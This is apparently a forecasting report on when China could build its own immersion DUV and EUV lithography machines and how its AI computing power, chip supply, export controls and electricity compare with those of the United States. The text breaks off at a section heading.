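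Another problem with the industry-level dates for immersion DUV is that part of the 30 years was spent waiting for demand. Nobody was trying to make 7 nm chips in 1988. Chipmakers moved down one node at a time, as customers became willing to pay for smaller transistors. China already wants 7 nm chips and could aim for them directly, so 2038 looks too late.

ASML's history can suggest how long it takes to succeed at EUV, but not how likely success is, because Nikon and Canon also worked on EUV and neither ever sold a commercial EUV machine. Comparisons with other complex products might help a little. The C919 airliner took China 15 years. If EUV took as long and the work began in 2021, it would be ready in 2036.

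### An EUV machine that makes light but no chips

A secret government project in Shenzhen built the EUV prototype that Reuters reported on in December 2025. The prototype made light but no working chips. The team finished it early that year, and it fills nearly an entire factory floor, according to Daily Sabah's reprint of the investigation, *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). AI Futures Project based its product-level forecast on this prototype, so the report isn't new evidence against the forecast.

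The way the prototype was built helps explain how China could go faster than ASML did. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's machines, and people with knowledge of the project said this would have been nearly impossible without those engineers. China has offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses that start at $420,000 to $700,000, and some of the Shenzhen recruits work under false names. About 100 recent graduates take lithography components apart and put them back together while cameras film their desks. Parts come from old ASML machines and from ASML's suppliers via secondhand markets, sometimes through companies that hide the real buyer.

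China also knows which approach works. ASML tried making EUV light from xenon before it switched to tin, and China can start with tin. Hiring experienced people has worked for Chinese chipmakers before. SMIC became a serious competitor after it recruited Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung and brought other engineers with him.

These shortcuts are more useful for building one machine than for building many, because salvaged parts run out and ASML's contracts forbid its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. The Shenzhen team has had particular trouble getting mirrors and other optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

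The light is also too weak, so each wafer takes longer to expose. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reported in August 2026 that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology had reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's sources. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

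Several Chinese companies are developing their own EUV light sources. In October the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited one in Shanghai but did not switch it on. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, about 6% of what ASML's sources produced when commercial EUV production began. The true gap is probably wider, because the company seems to have measured the light at the glowing tin, whereas ASML measures it after a mirror has collected it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The Russian article *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that staff at the exhibition said mass production was three to five years away. It also lists SMIC Capital among the company's investors, which is encouraging for China because ASML's customers helped fund its own long development.

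In November another company, EUVIC Optics, raised about $7 million, roughly a thirtieth of the price of one ASML EUV machine. Its founder says the company's prototype light source can already help find defects in chips and develop light-sensitive coatings, according to *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026), another Russian article. Neither company has built a complete lithography machine.

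In October a Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was developing EUV equipment but didn't say when it would be ready, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). Meanwhile Huawei is trying to get more out of older machines by placing circuits closer together and shortening the connections between them. It aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, though a denser design doesn't by itself make a chip cheap or easy to produce.

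The Chinese government wants the Shenzhen prototype to make working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Even then, large-scale production would probably be many years away. In 2008 AMD and IBM announced a working test chip with one layer printed using EUV, 12 years before TSMC began 5 nm production. At the same pace, China would begin commercial production in 2040 if its first chip came in 2028, or in 2042 if it came in 2030. It would have to move a few years faster than that to meet even the product-level dates.

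### Money and artificial intelligence

ASML's suppliers had to judge whether EUV would ever be profitable. Chinese suppliers face less of that risk because the government has made lithography a national goal. The third phase of its main chip investment fund has about $48 billion to spend, and lithography is one of its priorities. AI could also bring Chinese suppliers more demand. ASML's first EUV customers mostly made smartphone chips and bought tens of machines a year, while Chinese fabs could want more than 100.

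CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese state funding often produces duplicate efforts and keeps failing ones alive. It adds that local governments and companies exaggerate their progress to win attention in Beijing, and that past rumours of Chinese 5 nm machines proved false. In March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other chip companies also complained about duplication, calling China's toolmaking industry "small, fragmented, and weak" and asking for consolidation.

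AI could speed up China's work, whereas ASML developed its machines without that help. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which AI can already help to write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. AI would help much less with polishing mirrors or running test wafers. Suppose seven years of work remained before China had a 7 nm immersion machine, and AI made half of it five times as fast. The work would then take just over four years, so a machine expected in 2033 would arrive in about 2030. ASML's engineers would have AI too, but that wouldn't delay China, which only has to reach the standard that ASML met in 2015.

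### Suppliers and customers

The quality of a lithography machine's parts limits how well the machine works. ASML could buy parts from companies that already led their fields, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, but many Chinese suppliers grew out of university research and have never produced for a demanding commercial customer.

Photoresist, the coating that reacts to light, may be the weakest point. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion machines and have barely begun research on the kind that EUV needs, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). Even with its own machines, China might still have to buy photoresist from Japan, which could stop selling it.

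Toolmakers also need fabs willing to use their machines. ASML improved its EUV machines by working closely with TSMC, which ran real wafers through them and reported what went wrong. TrendForce (2025) considers getting this kind of data a larger barrier for China than copying the machine itself. SMIC can provide some of it, but its revenue is less than a tenth of TSMC's. Its engineers also have less experience at advanced nodes, so they may find it harder to tell whether the lithography machine or some other step caused a bad chip.

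SMEE's record shows how hard it is to find such customers. It built a prototype 90 nm machine in 2011 and has sold hardly any since. Its machines have done better in packaging, where the patterns are coarser. SMEE announced a 28 nm immersion machine in 2023, but no fab has put it to use.

Export controls have made fabs more willing to try Chinese tools. Since the end of 2025, the government has also required companies that add chipmaking capacity to buy at least half of the equipment from domestic suppliers. Chinese toolmakers now have more than 40% of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition tools, but only 18% for lithography machines, mostly those used for older chips and packaging.

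SMEE may be doing better than these figures suggest. In November 2026 it said that leading Chinese chipmakers had used its machines to help produce more than 10 million wafers (Global Times, *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*). If that is true, Chinese fabs trust SMEE more than AI Futures Project assumed. But this is the company's own figure, reported by a state-owned newspaper, and the machines are dry ones, which print much coarser patterns than immersion machines.

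### The first five immersion machines

On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines. Reuters identified it the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. The company planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. ASML makes about 130 a year, but its shares fell 8% on the news.

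DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that fabs were beginning to test them at 28 nm. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for AI Futures Project, whose forecast was only a month old. That headline misstates the forecast, whose dates for immersion DUV begin in 2032. More importantly, the forecast is about large-scale commercial use at 7 nm, not early tests at 28 nm.

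The July news is therefore close to what the product-level method would predict, and it doesn't refute the forecast. AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to offer a machine in 2027 similar to ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. If Aishengna reached that level in 2026, the same method gives 2032 to 2035 for 7 nm, only a year earlier than before.

Aishengna's machine can reportedly make 7 nm chips by multipatterning, but a machine that aligns its exposures accurately enough for 28 nm chips may ruin most 7 nm chips. The company has not published the machine's accuracy or speed. *China's top chip execs admit fragmentation is undermining the country's ASML alternative*, a Tom's Hardware article published before the July news, argued that going below 10 nm would take redesigned machines and several more years.

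Getting the machines to work reliably could take a while. According to *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026), Korean experts expect two to three years of testing and an initial yield of 10–20%, far below the roughly 90% needed for profitable production. State support could let Chinese fabs tolerate poor yields for longer than a private company would. Aishengna also imports many critical parts from Japan, and it planned only five machines for 2026 because deliveries were late. Its plan for 20 machines in 2027 looks ambitious because Japan could restrict those parts.

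Still, the small number of machines shouldn't reassure Washington too much. Suppose each machine exposed 100 wafers an hour and ran half the time, and a 7 nm wafer needed 40 immersion exposures. The 25 machines planned through 2027 could then process about 23,000 wafers a month, slightly more than TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona site. If they worked at 7 nm, China could reach the milestone years before the forecast's earliest date. The best evidence that they do would be SMIC using them to make chips in volume. So far, the news is a modest reason to expect Chinese 7 nm immersion machines in the early 2030s instead of the mid-2030s.

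### Comparing the forecasts

Many of the forecasts that seem to disagree with these dates describe an easier milestone. TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) reports that the bank UBS thinks China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years but is unlikely to develop EUV within ten. UBS puts China about where ASML was in 2004, 15 years before ASML was mass-producing EUV machines. If China took as long, it would be mass-producing them by 2041, well within AI Futures Project's range.

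Dylan Patel's dates for working Chinese EUV machines and fully domestic DUV machines, both 2030, sound much earlier. But he meant pre-commercial EUV machines. ASML's were pre-commercial for 13 years, so he could be right even if China doesn't use EUV on a large scale before the 2040s. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China could demonstrate one EUV machine but probably couldn't make one suitable for high-volume production within a decade, according to Lokmat Times' *China's EUV ambitions unlikely to materialize this decade*.

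| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Large-scale use at 7 nm in 2032–2038 | Large-scale use at 5 nm in 2037–2044 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | Fully domestic machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| UBS, September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Ahn, April 2026 | No date | High-volume production unlikely before 2036 |
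| People close to the Shenzhen project, December 2025 | No date | Working chips from the prototype by 2030 |

China has tended to miss its targets for lithography machines. An official roadmap from 2015 called for China to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, but Aishengna started in 2026, more than a year late. The roadmap also called for Chinese companies to supply half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines before 2020, and SMEE's sales never came close to that share. More recently, a group of Chinese academics and chip executives proposed a trial 7 nm production line that would use only domestic equipment. If China had such a line by 2030, when its current five-year plan ends, large-scale use might follow in the early 2030s.

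RAND's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* tests whether experts or crowds are better at this kind of forecasting. It compares a crowd of online forecasters with a Delphi panel, in which experts discuss the question and can revise their answers. The crowd's questions, listed in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *China's Lithography Leap*, were whether before 2026 a Chinese organisation would produce an immersion DUV machine able to process at least 140 wafers an hour, and whether before 2030 one would produce or sell an EUV machine able to process at least 90 wafers an hour.

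According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026), both groups named similar factors, and the Delphi panel was slightly more accurate. The panel stressed how little time China had. Only the first deadline has passed, and no Chinese immersion machine was known to have reached the required speed by then, so the more sceptical group would have scored better whichever method it used. The result is therefore little evidence of which method is better over longer periods.

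AI Futures Project finds such forecasts useful but warns that small differences in wording matter. For example, Metaculus, a forecasting site, asks when China will make a "fully functional" EUV machine. A single prototype might meet that description many years before fabs could use such machines in volume. RAND's questions avoid this problem by requiring a minimum speed. But a fast immersion machine would meet the first requirement even if it could print only 28 nm chips, which wouldn't help China much with AI.

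If transformative AI arrived in 2028, China would have to begin its rollout with chips made on imported machines or made abroad. Its own immersion machines might add large numbers of 7 nm chips from the early 2030s, in time to help with a rollout that lasted until 2035. Chinese EUV machines would probably come too late. If transformative AI arrived in 2035, China might already have fabs full of its own immersion machines, but it would still be a technological generation or more behind TSMC.

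## How much computing power China has and can add

China cannot yet build its own lithography machines in volume, so SMIC makes some AI chips on imported ones. Chinese companies also buy foreign chips legally, smuggle them in, or rent time on chips in foreign data centres. At the end of 2025 China had about a seventh as much AI computing power as the United States, and it fell further behind in 2026.

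### What each country has and adds

At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, if the 72% and 10% shares in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* apply to the world's stock of about 20 million. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

Yearly additions matter more than the existing stock because production is growing fast. The combined computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. In 2026 Nvidia will ship chips with the computing power of about 23 million H100s, more than the whole world had when the year began. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Epoch AI considers 6% the most that Huawei could plausibly reach. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the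 computing power.

If the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's chips, it will add about 17 million H100-equivalents from Nvidia in 2026. That excludes Google's own chips, whose supplier, Broadcom, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter.

Workers began clearing land for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. By August 2026 it had three working AI buildings with computing power equal to that of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that this will reach 141,000 by early 2028. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, already has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

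### Why official Chinese figures look so different

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, estimates that China has a larger share of the world's AI computing power than the United States. CAICT and Epoch AI seem to disagree mostly about how much the United States has. In mid-2025 the ministry put China's AI computing power at 788 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second). If those are 16-bit operations, the total equals about 800,000 H100s, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for China. That could exceed the American total only if the count left out most of the chips in American data centres. A count based on server sales might leave them out, since Google, for example, builds its own servers.

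Independent counts are more likely to miss Chinese chips. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who used Epoch AI's data on large clusters, warned that the Chinese figures covered only verified systems and should be read as a minimum. Even so, Epoch AI gave China 15% of the world's cluster performance in May 2025, more than its share of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses that count to put China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts.

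These estimates all fall between 10% and 15%. Even if Epoch AI had missed half of China's chips, the United States would still have had more than three times as many as China at the end of 2025.

### From SMIC's wafers to Huawei's chips

Huawei made its earlier AI chips partly from foreign parts. In 2024 it got around American controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

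The newer Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC. SMIC's most advanced mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. SMIC plans two further generations over the next five years, but Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense throughout.

Low yields probably influenced the 950's design. Defects fall roughly at random on a wafer, so a larger die (the piece of silicon that becomes a processor) is more likely to contain one. The 910C had two dies of about 665 mm², while the 950 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI assumes that 70% of SMIC's small phone processors worked. At the same defect density, 18% of the 910C's dies would work, compared with about 35% of the 950's.

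On these figures, SMIC could make roughly 2.4 million Ascend 950 chips a year if it gave them 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer has room for about 140 dies, of which 49 work. Each chip needs two working dies, and a fifth of the chips fail during packaging. Each finished chip is equivalent to about half an H100, so a year's production would equal about 1.2 million H100s.

SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm output, so the number of wafers is a guess. The low and high cases vary both that number and the yield.

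| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month for AI chips | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Yield | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Working dies per wafer | 28 | 49 | 84 |
| Chips that survive packaging | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Ascend 950s a year | 670,000 | 2.4 million | 9.1 million |
| H100-equivalents a year | 340,000 | 1.2 million | 4.5 million |
| Share of American additions from Nvidia in 2026 | 2% | 7% | 26% |

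Yield, the share of chips that work, matters about as much as the number of wafers. SMIC would gain more working chips by raising its yield from 35% to 60% than by buying 50% more machines.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.1 million Ascend 950s in 2026. At the middle yield, that would take about 4,500 wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone processors and AI chips for other companies, but the supply of processors is probably not limiting Huawei at the moment.

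### Memory is scarcer than processors

Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory. Before American controls on it took effect at the end of 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The 1.5 million Ascends that Huawei makes this year draw on four sources:

| Memory | Ascends in 2026 |
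|---|---|
| Ordinary low-power memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Only about one Ascend chip in six will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use the slower kind found in phones and laptops, which is less of a handicap for reading prompts than for writing answers. To handle a request, a model first reads the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then writes its answer one token at a time, which requires fetching the model's weights from memory again and again. Huawei designed the chips with slower memory for reading prompts and saves its scarce fast memory for chips that write answers.

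SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. But Huawei has to share this supply with rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba, and CXMT's memory is two generations behind the best foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that Huawei, if limited to Chinese memory, will make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

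By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors will be a large part of China's shortfall in computing power. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can supply to Huawei, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte will rise from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times.

Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that China's high-bandwidth memory production grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but about as much computing power as the entire United States had at the end of 2025.

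### Bought, smuggled and rented

Smuggled chips may have made up a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods, one based on allegations that chips left legitimate supply chains, adjusted for false claims and undiscovered cases, and the other on the number of chips sold by dealers in China. The overlap between the results is reassuring, though both depend on guesses about an illegal trade.

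Trade statistics offer some support for the estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, the $3.2 billion difference would buy at most about 80,000 chips, so Malaysia alone can't explain the whole estimate.

China's legal chip purchases have been easier to approve than to complete. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China, case by case. Records released by a House committee chairman show that the department approved 879,868 advanced chips for export between December 2025 and May 2026, according to RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The H200 has the same processor as the H100 and better memory. If all the approved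 chips had been H200s and had arrived, they would have matched Huawei's output for 2026.

Most of the H200 chips apparently didn't reach China. Sales were reportedly "minimal" as of July, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped selling the chip there. Chinese regulators had told companies in 2025 to avoid some Nvidia chips, but it isn't clear how much this contributed to the low sales. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and nearby markets in the three months to October, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

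Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude rented computing power, and its import figures count chips in the country where they are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total.

The United States has begun to restrict this trade. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some chip shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, operators may also need a licence before they start serving such customers with chips they already have. Enforcing the rule could reduce the computing power that Chinese companies get from outside China.

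Smuggling and renting can be hard to tell apart. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. In late October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset. The scandal that followed at Nvidia led members of both parties to push for tighter controls, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

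### The sales that could have closed the gap

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports export controls, estimated how different policies would affect the American advantage in computing power in 2026. With no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China. If the government allowed sales of Nvidia's B30A, a cut-down version of its Blackwell chips, the United States would add less than four times as much. If it also allowed sales of comparable chips from other American companies, China could add 1.1 times as much as the United States in the most extreme case.

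The estimates depend heavily on chip imports because China makes so few good chips itself. A few million from abroad would be several times what Huawei can make. The B30A's lower performance wouldn't be much of an obstacle. The think tank calculated that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s, a difference that Chinese subsidies could easily cover.

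President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A to China. He allowed sales of the H200, but few seem to have gone through. So 2026 has been closest to the first scenario, except that smuggling probably continued. Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, which suggests a national output of 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Smuggling at the average pace of 2024 and 2025 would add about 330,000.

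| H100-equivalents | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 14 million | 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| Added in 2026 | At least 17 million | About 1.4 million | 12 to 1 |
| Stock at the end of 2026 | At least 31 million | About 3.4 million | 9 to 1 |

The American additions include only Nvidia's chips, so the true ratios are probably higher. The Chinese additions leave out legal imports, and including those would lower the ratios.

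Selling chips to China can also leave fewer for American buyers. The H200 uses the same kind of memory as Nvidia's better B200, and that memory is scarce. If memory makers couldn't increase supply, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, according to the Institute for Progress. American buyers would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. The loss would be smaller if memory makers could expand or if Nvidia had H200s left over.

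### The MATCH Act

American chip controls would be less effective if SMIC and CXMT could keep expanding with foreign machines. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to prevent this expansion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of immersion DUV machines to any buyer in China. Suppliers would also need licences to sell equipment, spare parts or technical support to five companies named in the bill, SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, YMTC and Hua Hong, and the government would normally refuse them.

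The bill would give allied governments, mainly the Dutch and the Japanese, 150 days to adopt similar rules. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The bill would also write existing controls into law, so that no president could drop them without Congress.

Servicing may be the most important part of chip controls, because a ban on it would affect China's current chip production as well as its growth, while a ban on new machines affects only the growth. American toolmakers already can't maintain equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can, including machines they could no longer sell there. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap.

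A servicing ban would reduce SMIC's output gradually, as parts wore out and machines that had lost some of their accuracy ruined more chips. If SMIC's machines went from running 90% of the time to 70%, and its yield fell from 35% to 30%, its output of working chips would drop by a third. SMIC could delay this by stockpiling parts, stripping some machines to repair others, or hiring former ASML staff.

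Even a loss of that size might not reduce Huawei's output at first, because memory limits that output more than processors do. The greater damage could be at CXMT, which also uses DUV machines to make its chips. If CXMT expanded more slowly, Huawei would have less memory just as its stockpile of foreign memory ran out.

The servicing ban has since become weaker. On 3 December 2026 the last Senate leader whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on AI chips. ASML and its peers would now be allowed to service restricted machines with American permission. The Commerce Department would regain some of the discretion the bill was meant to remove, and a government that wanted good relations with Beijing could approve most requests.

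Congress had not yet passed the defence bill in early December, although it has passed one every year for half a century. If the bill became law at the end of the month, the talks with allies could last until mid-2027. Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.

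China's commerce ministry said in April that it would "resolutely take necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *China denounces US House panel move to tighten chip tool export controls* (2026). China's strongest response would probably be to restrict rare earth exports again.

### Whether export controls slow China down

Supporters of the controls can point to the production figures. Huawei is short of memory because it can't buy foreign stacks, and its processors are weak because SMIC can't buy EUV machines. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, deliberately more than it seems able to make, and still found that Huawei would fall further behind Nvidia. The Council expects China's shortage to get worse because demand for AI is growing faster than Huawei's output.

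The shortage has affected Chinese laboratories directly. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips and couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. Part of the problem is Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's.

Opponents answer that the controls gave Huawei customers with no better choice, which no subsidy could have done. In their view, every Chinese laboratory that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips finds faults that Huawei can fix, and the improved chips then attract more laboratories. In Geopolitechs' 2025 account *Huawei Executive*, an executive claims that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American curbs. That claim is hard to reconcile with the output figures, but Chinese chips have made progress. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are starting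 to train others.

The evidence on training is still limited. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that Huawei's Ascend chips had done some of the training. But Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes that "training" can mean anything from the huge first stage to much smaller adjustments afterwards, and Huawei didn't say which stage used its chips.

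Huawei also plans to improve its chips by stacking one layer of processor circuits on top of another, which requires precise bonding machines instead of better lithography. Most of these machines are free of export controls, and China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter.

Huawei is stacking phone chips first and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend AI chip until 2030, because large chips are much harder to stack. At a defect rate that lets 70% of phone chips work, only about 1% of stacks made from two very large AI dies would work. Nvidia expects to ship its own stacked chips in 2028.

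If a shortage of memory limits Huawei's chip production, Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so selling Nvidia chips to China would add to the country's total computing power without holding Huawei back. Nvidia's sales could hurt Huawei once it can make more chips than it can sell, perhaps late in the decade, by taking customers who help it improve. Tight chip controls therefore look sensible to anyone who expects transformative AI by 2030. If transformative AI comes in 2035 or later, the case for controls is weaker, because by then they could have helped create a stronger Chinese chip industry.

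China might have pursued self-sufficiency even without American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, and China's major chip programmes began years before the 2022 controls. American policy has been erratic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that in January Washington reopened H200 sales while Congress was trying to restrict remote access to similar chips. This inconsistency gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own chips without reliably denying them American ones.

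### Enough to run the system, but for whom

Pooling its chips might let China train a transformative system, but it would not give China more chips to run the system on. The earlier estimates of AI workers per gigawatt imply that each H100-equivalent could run between about half an AI worker and 15. At the end of 2026, China's 3.4 million H100-equivalents could run between 1.6 million and 52 million AI workers, and America's 31 million could run between 15 million and 480 million. China has about 730 million employed people, more than four times as many as the United States. In the high case, China would have one AI worker for every 14 employed people, while the United States would have almost three for every employed person.

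Chips might therefore limit the Chinese economy long after they stopped limiting the American one. Military power depends less on the size of the workforce than the economy does. Even in the low case, China's 1.6 million AI workers could staff a very large cyberwarfare programme, although the United States could run nine times as many workers.

H100-equivalents may understate China's position in inference, because they leave out memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can read its memory. An Ascend with fast memory has about the same bandwidth as an H100. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output in 2028 would be 3.2% of Nvidia's in memory bandwidth, compared with 1% in arithmetic. Huawei can also connect thousands of weak chips into one system, which suits models that spread their work over many chips.

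On the other hand, better software and more mature networks let Nvidia's customers use more of the performance they pay for. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Chinese companies will benefit from some of the same improvements, but so far most of the new hardware has gone to American companies.

The United States also has more chips that it could reassign to a new system. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI laboratories use less than half of the world's AI computing power. American cloud companies own much of the rest and could rent it to whoever invented transformative AI. Chinese companies have fewer chips to reassign. They also have less money to buy more, because the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

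Some forecasters expect China's share of the world's computing power to grow. Europe 2031 assumes it will reach about 15% by 2031. Huawei's output would have to grow much faster than Nvidia's for that to happen, unless China imported many more chips. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, China might have as many H100-equivalents in 2031 as the United States had at the end of 2026. If that was enough to deploy transformative AI, China would be four or five years behind on chips, and it would deploy first only if American organisations took at least that much longer to adopt the technology.

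## Whether electricity changes the order

China is short of chips but has plenty of electricity, while the United States has most of the chips and some trouble powering them. The AI Futures Project thinks power matters less than chips, because electricity is useless for AI without them. Others think cheap power lets China make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

### Two power systems

China used 10,368 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). That was about two and a half times the American total in Energy Connects' *Record US power demand brings AI-energy nexus into sharp focus*. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026) reports a lower figure for generation, 9,716 TWh, because it leaves out small producers. One gigawatt running all year produces 8.76 TWh.

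The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that in 2024 the United States accounted for 45% of the electricity that the world's data centres used, and China for 25%. The world total rose 17% in 2025. The table assumes that both countries kept their shares.

| 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 4,195 TWh | 10,368 TWh |
| Growth in a year | 2% | 5% |
| Solar capacity added | 43 GW | 311 GW |
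| Used by data centres (estimate) | 220 TWh | 120 TWh |
| Data centres' share of all electricity | 5% | 1% |

China's electricity use grew by about 490 TWh in 2025, roughly as much as all the world's data centres used. American use grew by about 80 TWh, and the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* attributes half of that growth to data centres.

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, according to Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity* (2026). This figure overstates its lead, because 430 GW of it was wind and solar, which usually produce well below their capacity. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47% of China's total capacity but only 22% of output. On these figures they produce about 16% of their capacity on average,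 so the new wind and solar adds about 70 GW of average output. The other 113 GW was mostly coal and gas plants. If those ran 80% of the time, they would add about 90 GW, for a total of about 160 GW.

China added about 270 GW of generating capacity in the first ten months of 2026, down from 398 GW in the same months of 2025. But almost all of the decline was in solar, which produces the least electricity per gigawatt built.

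### Waiting for the grid

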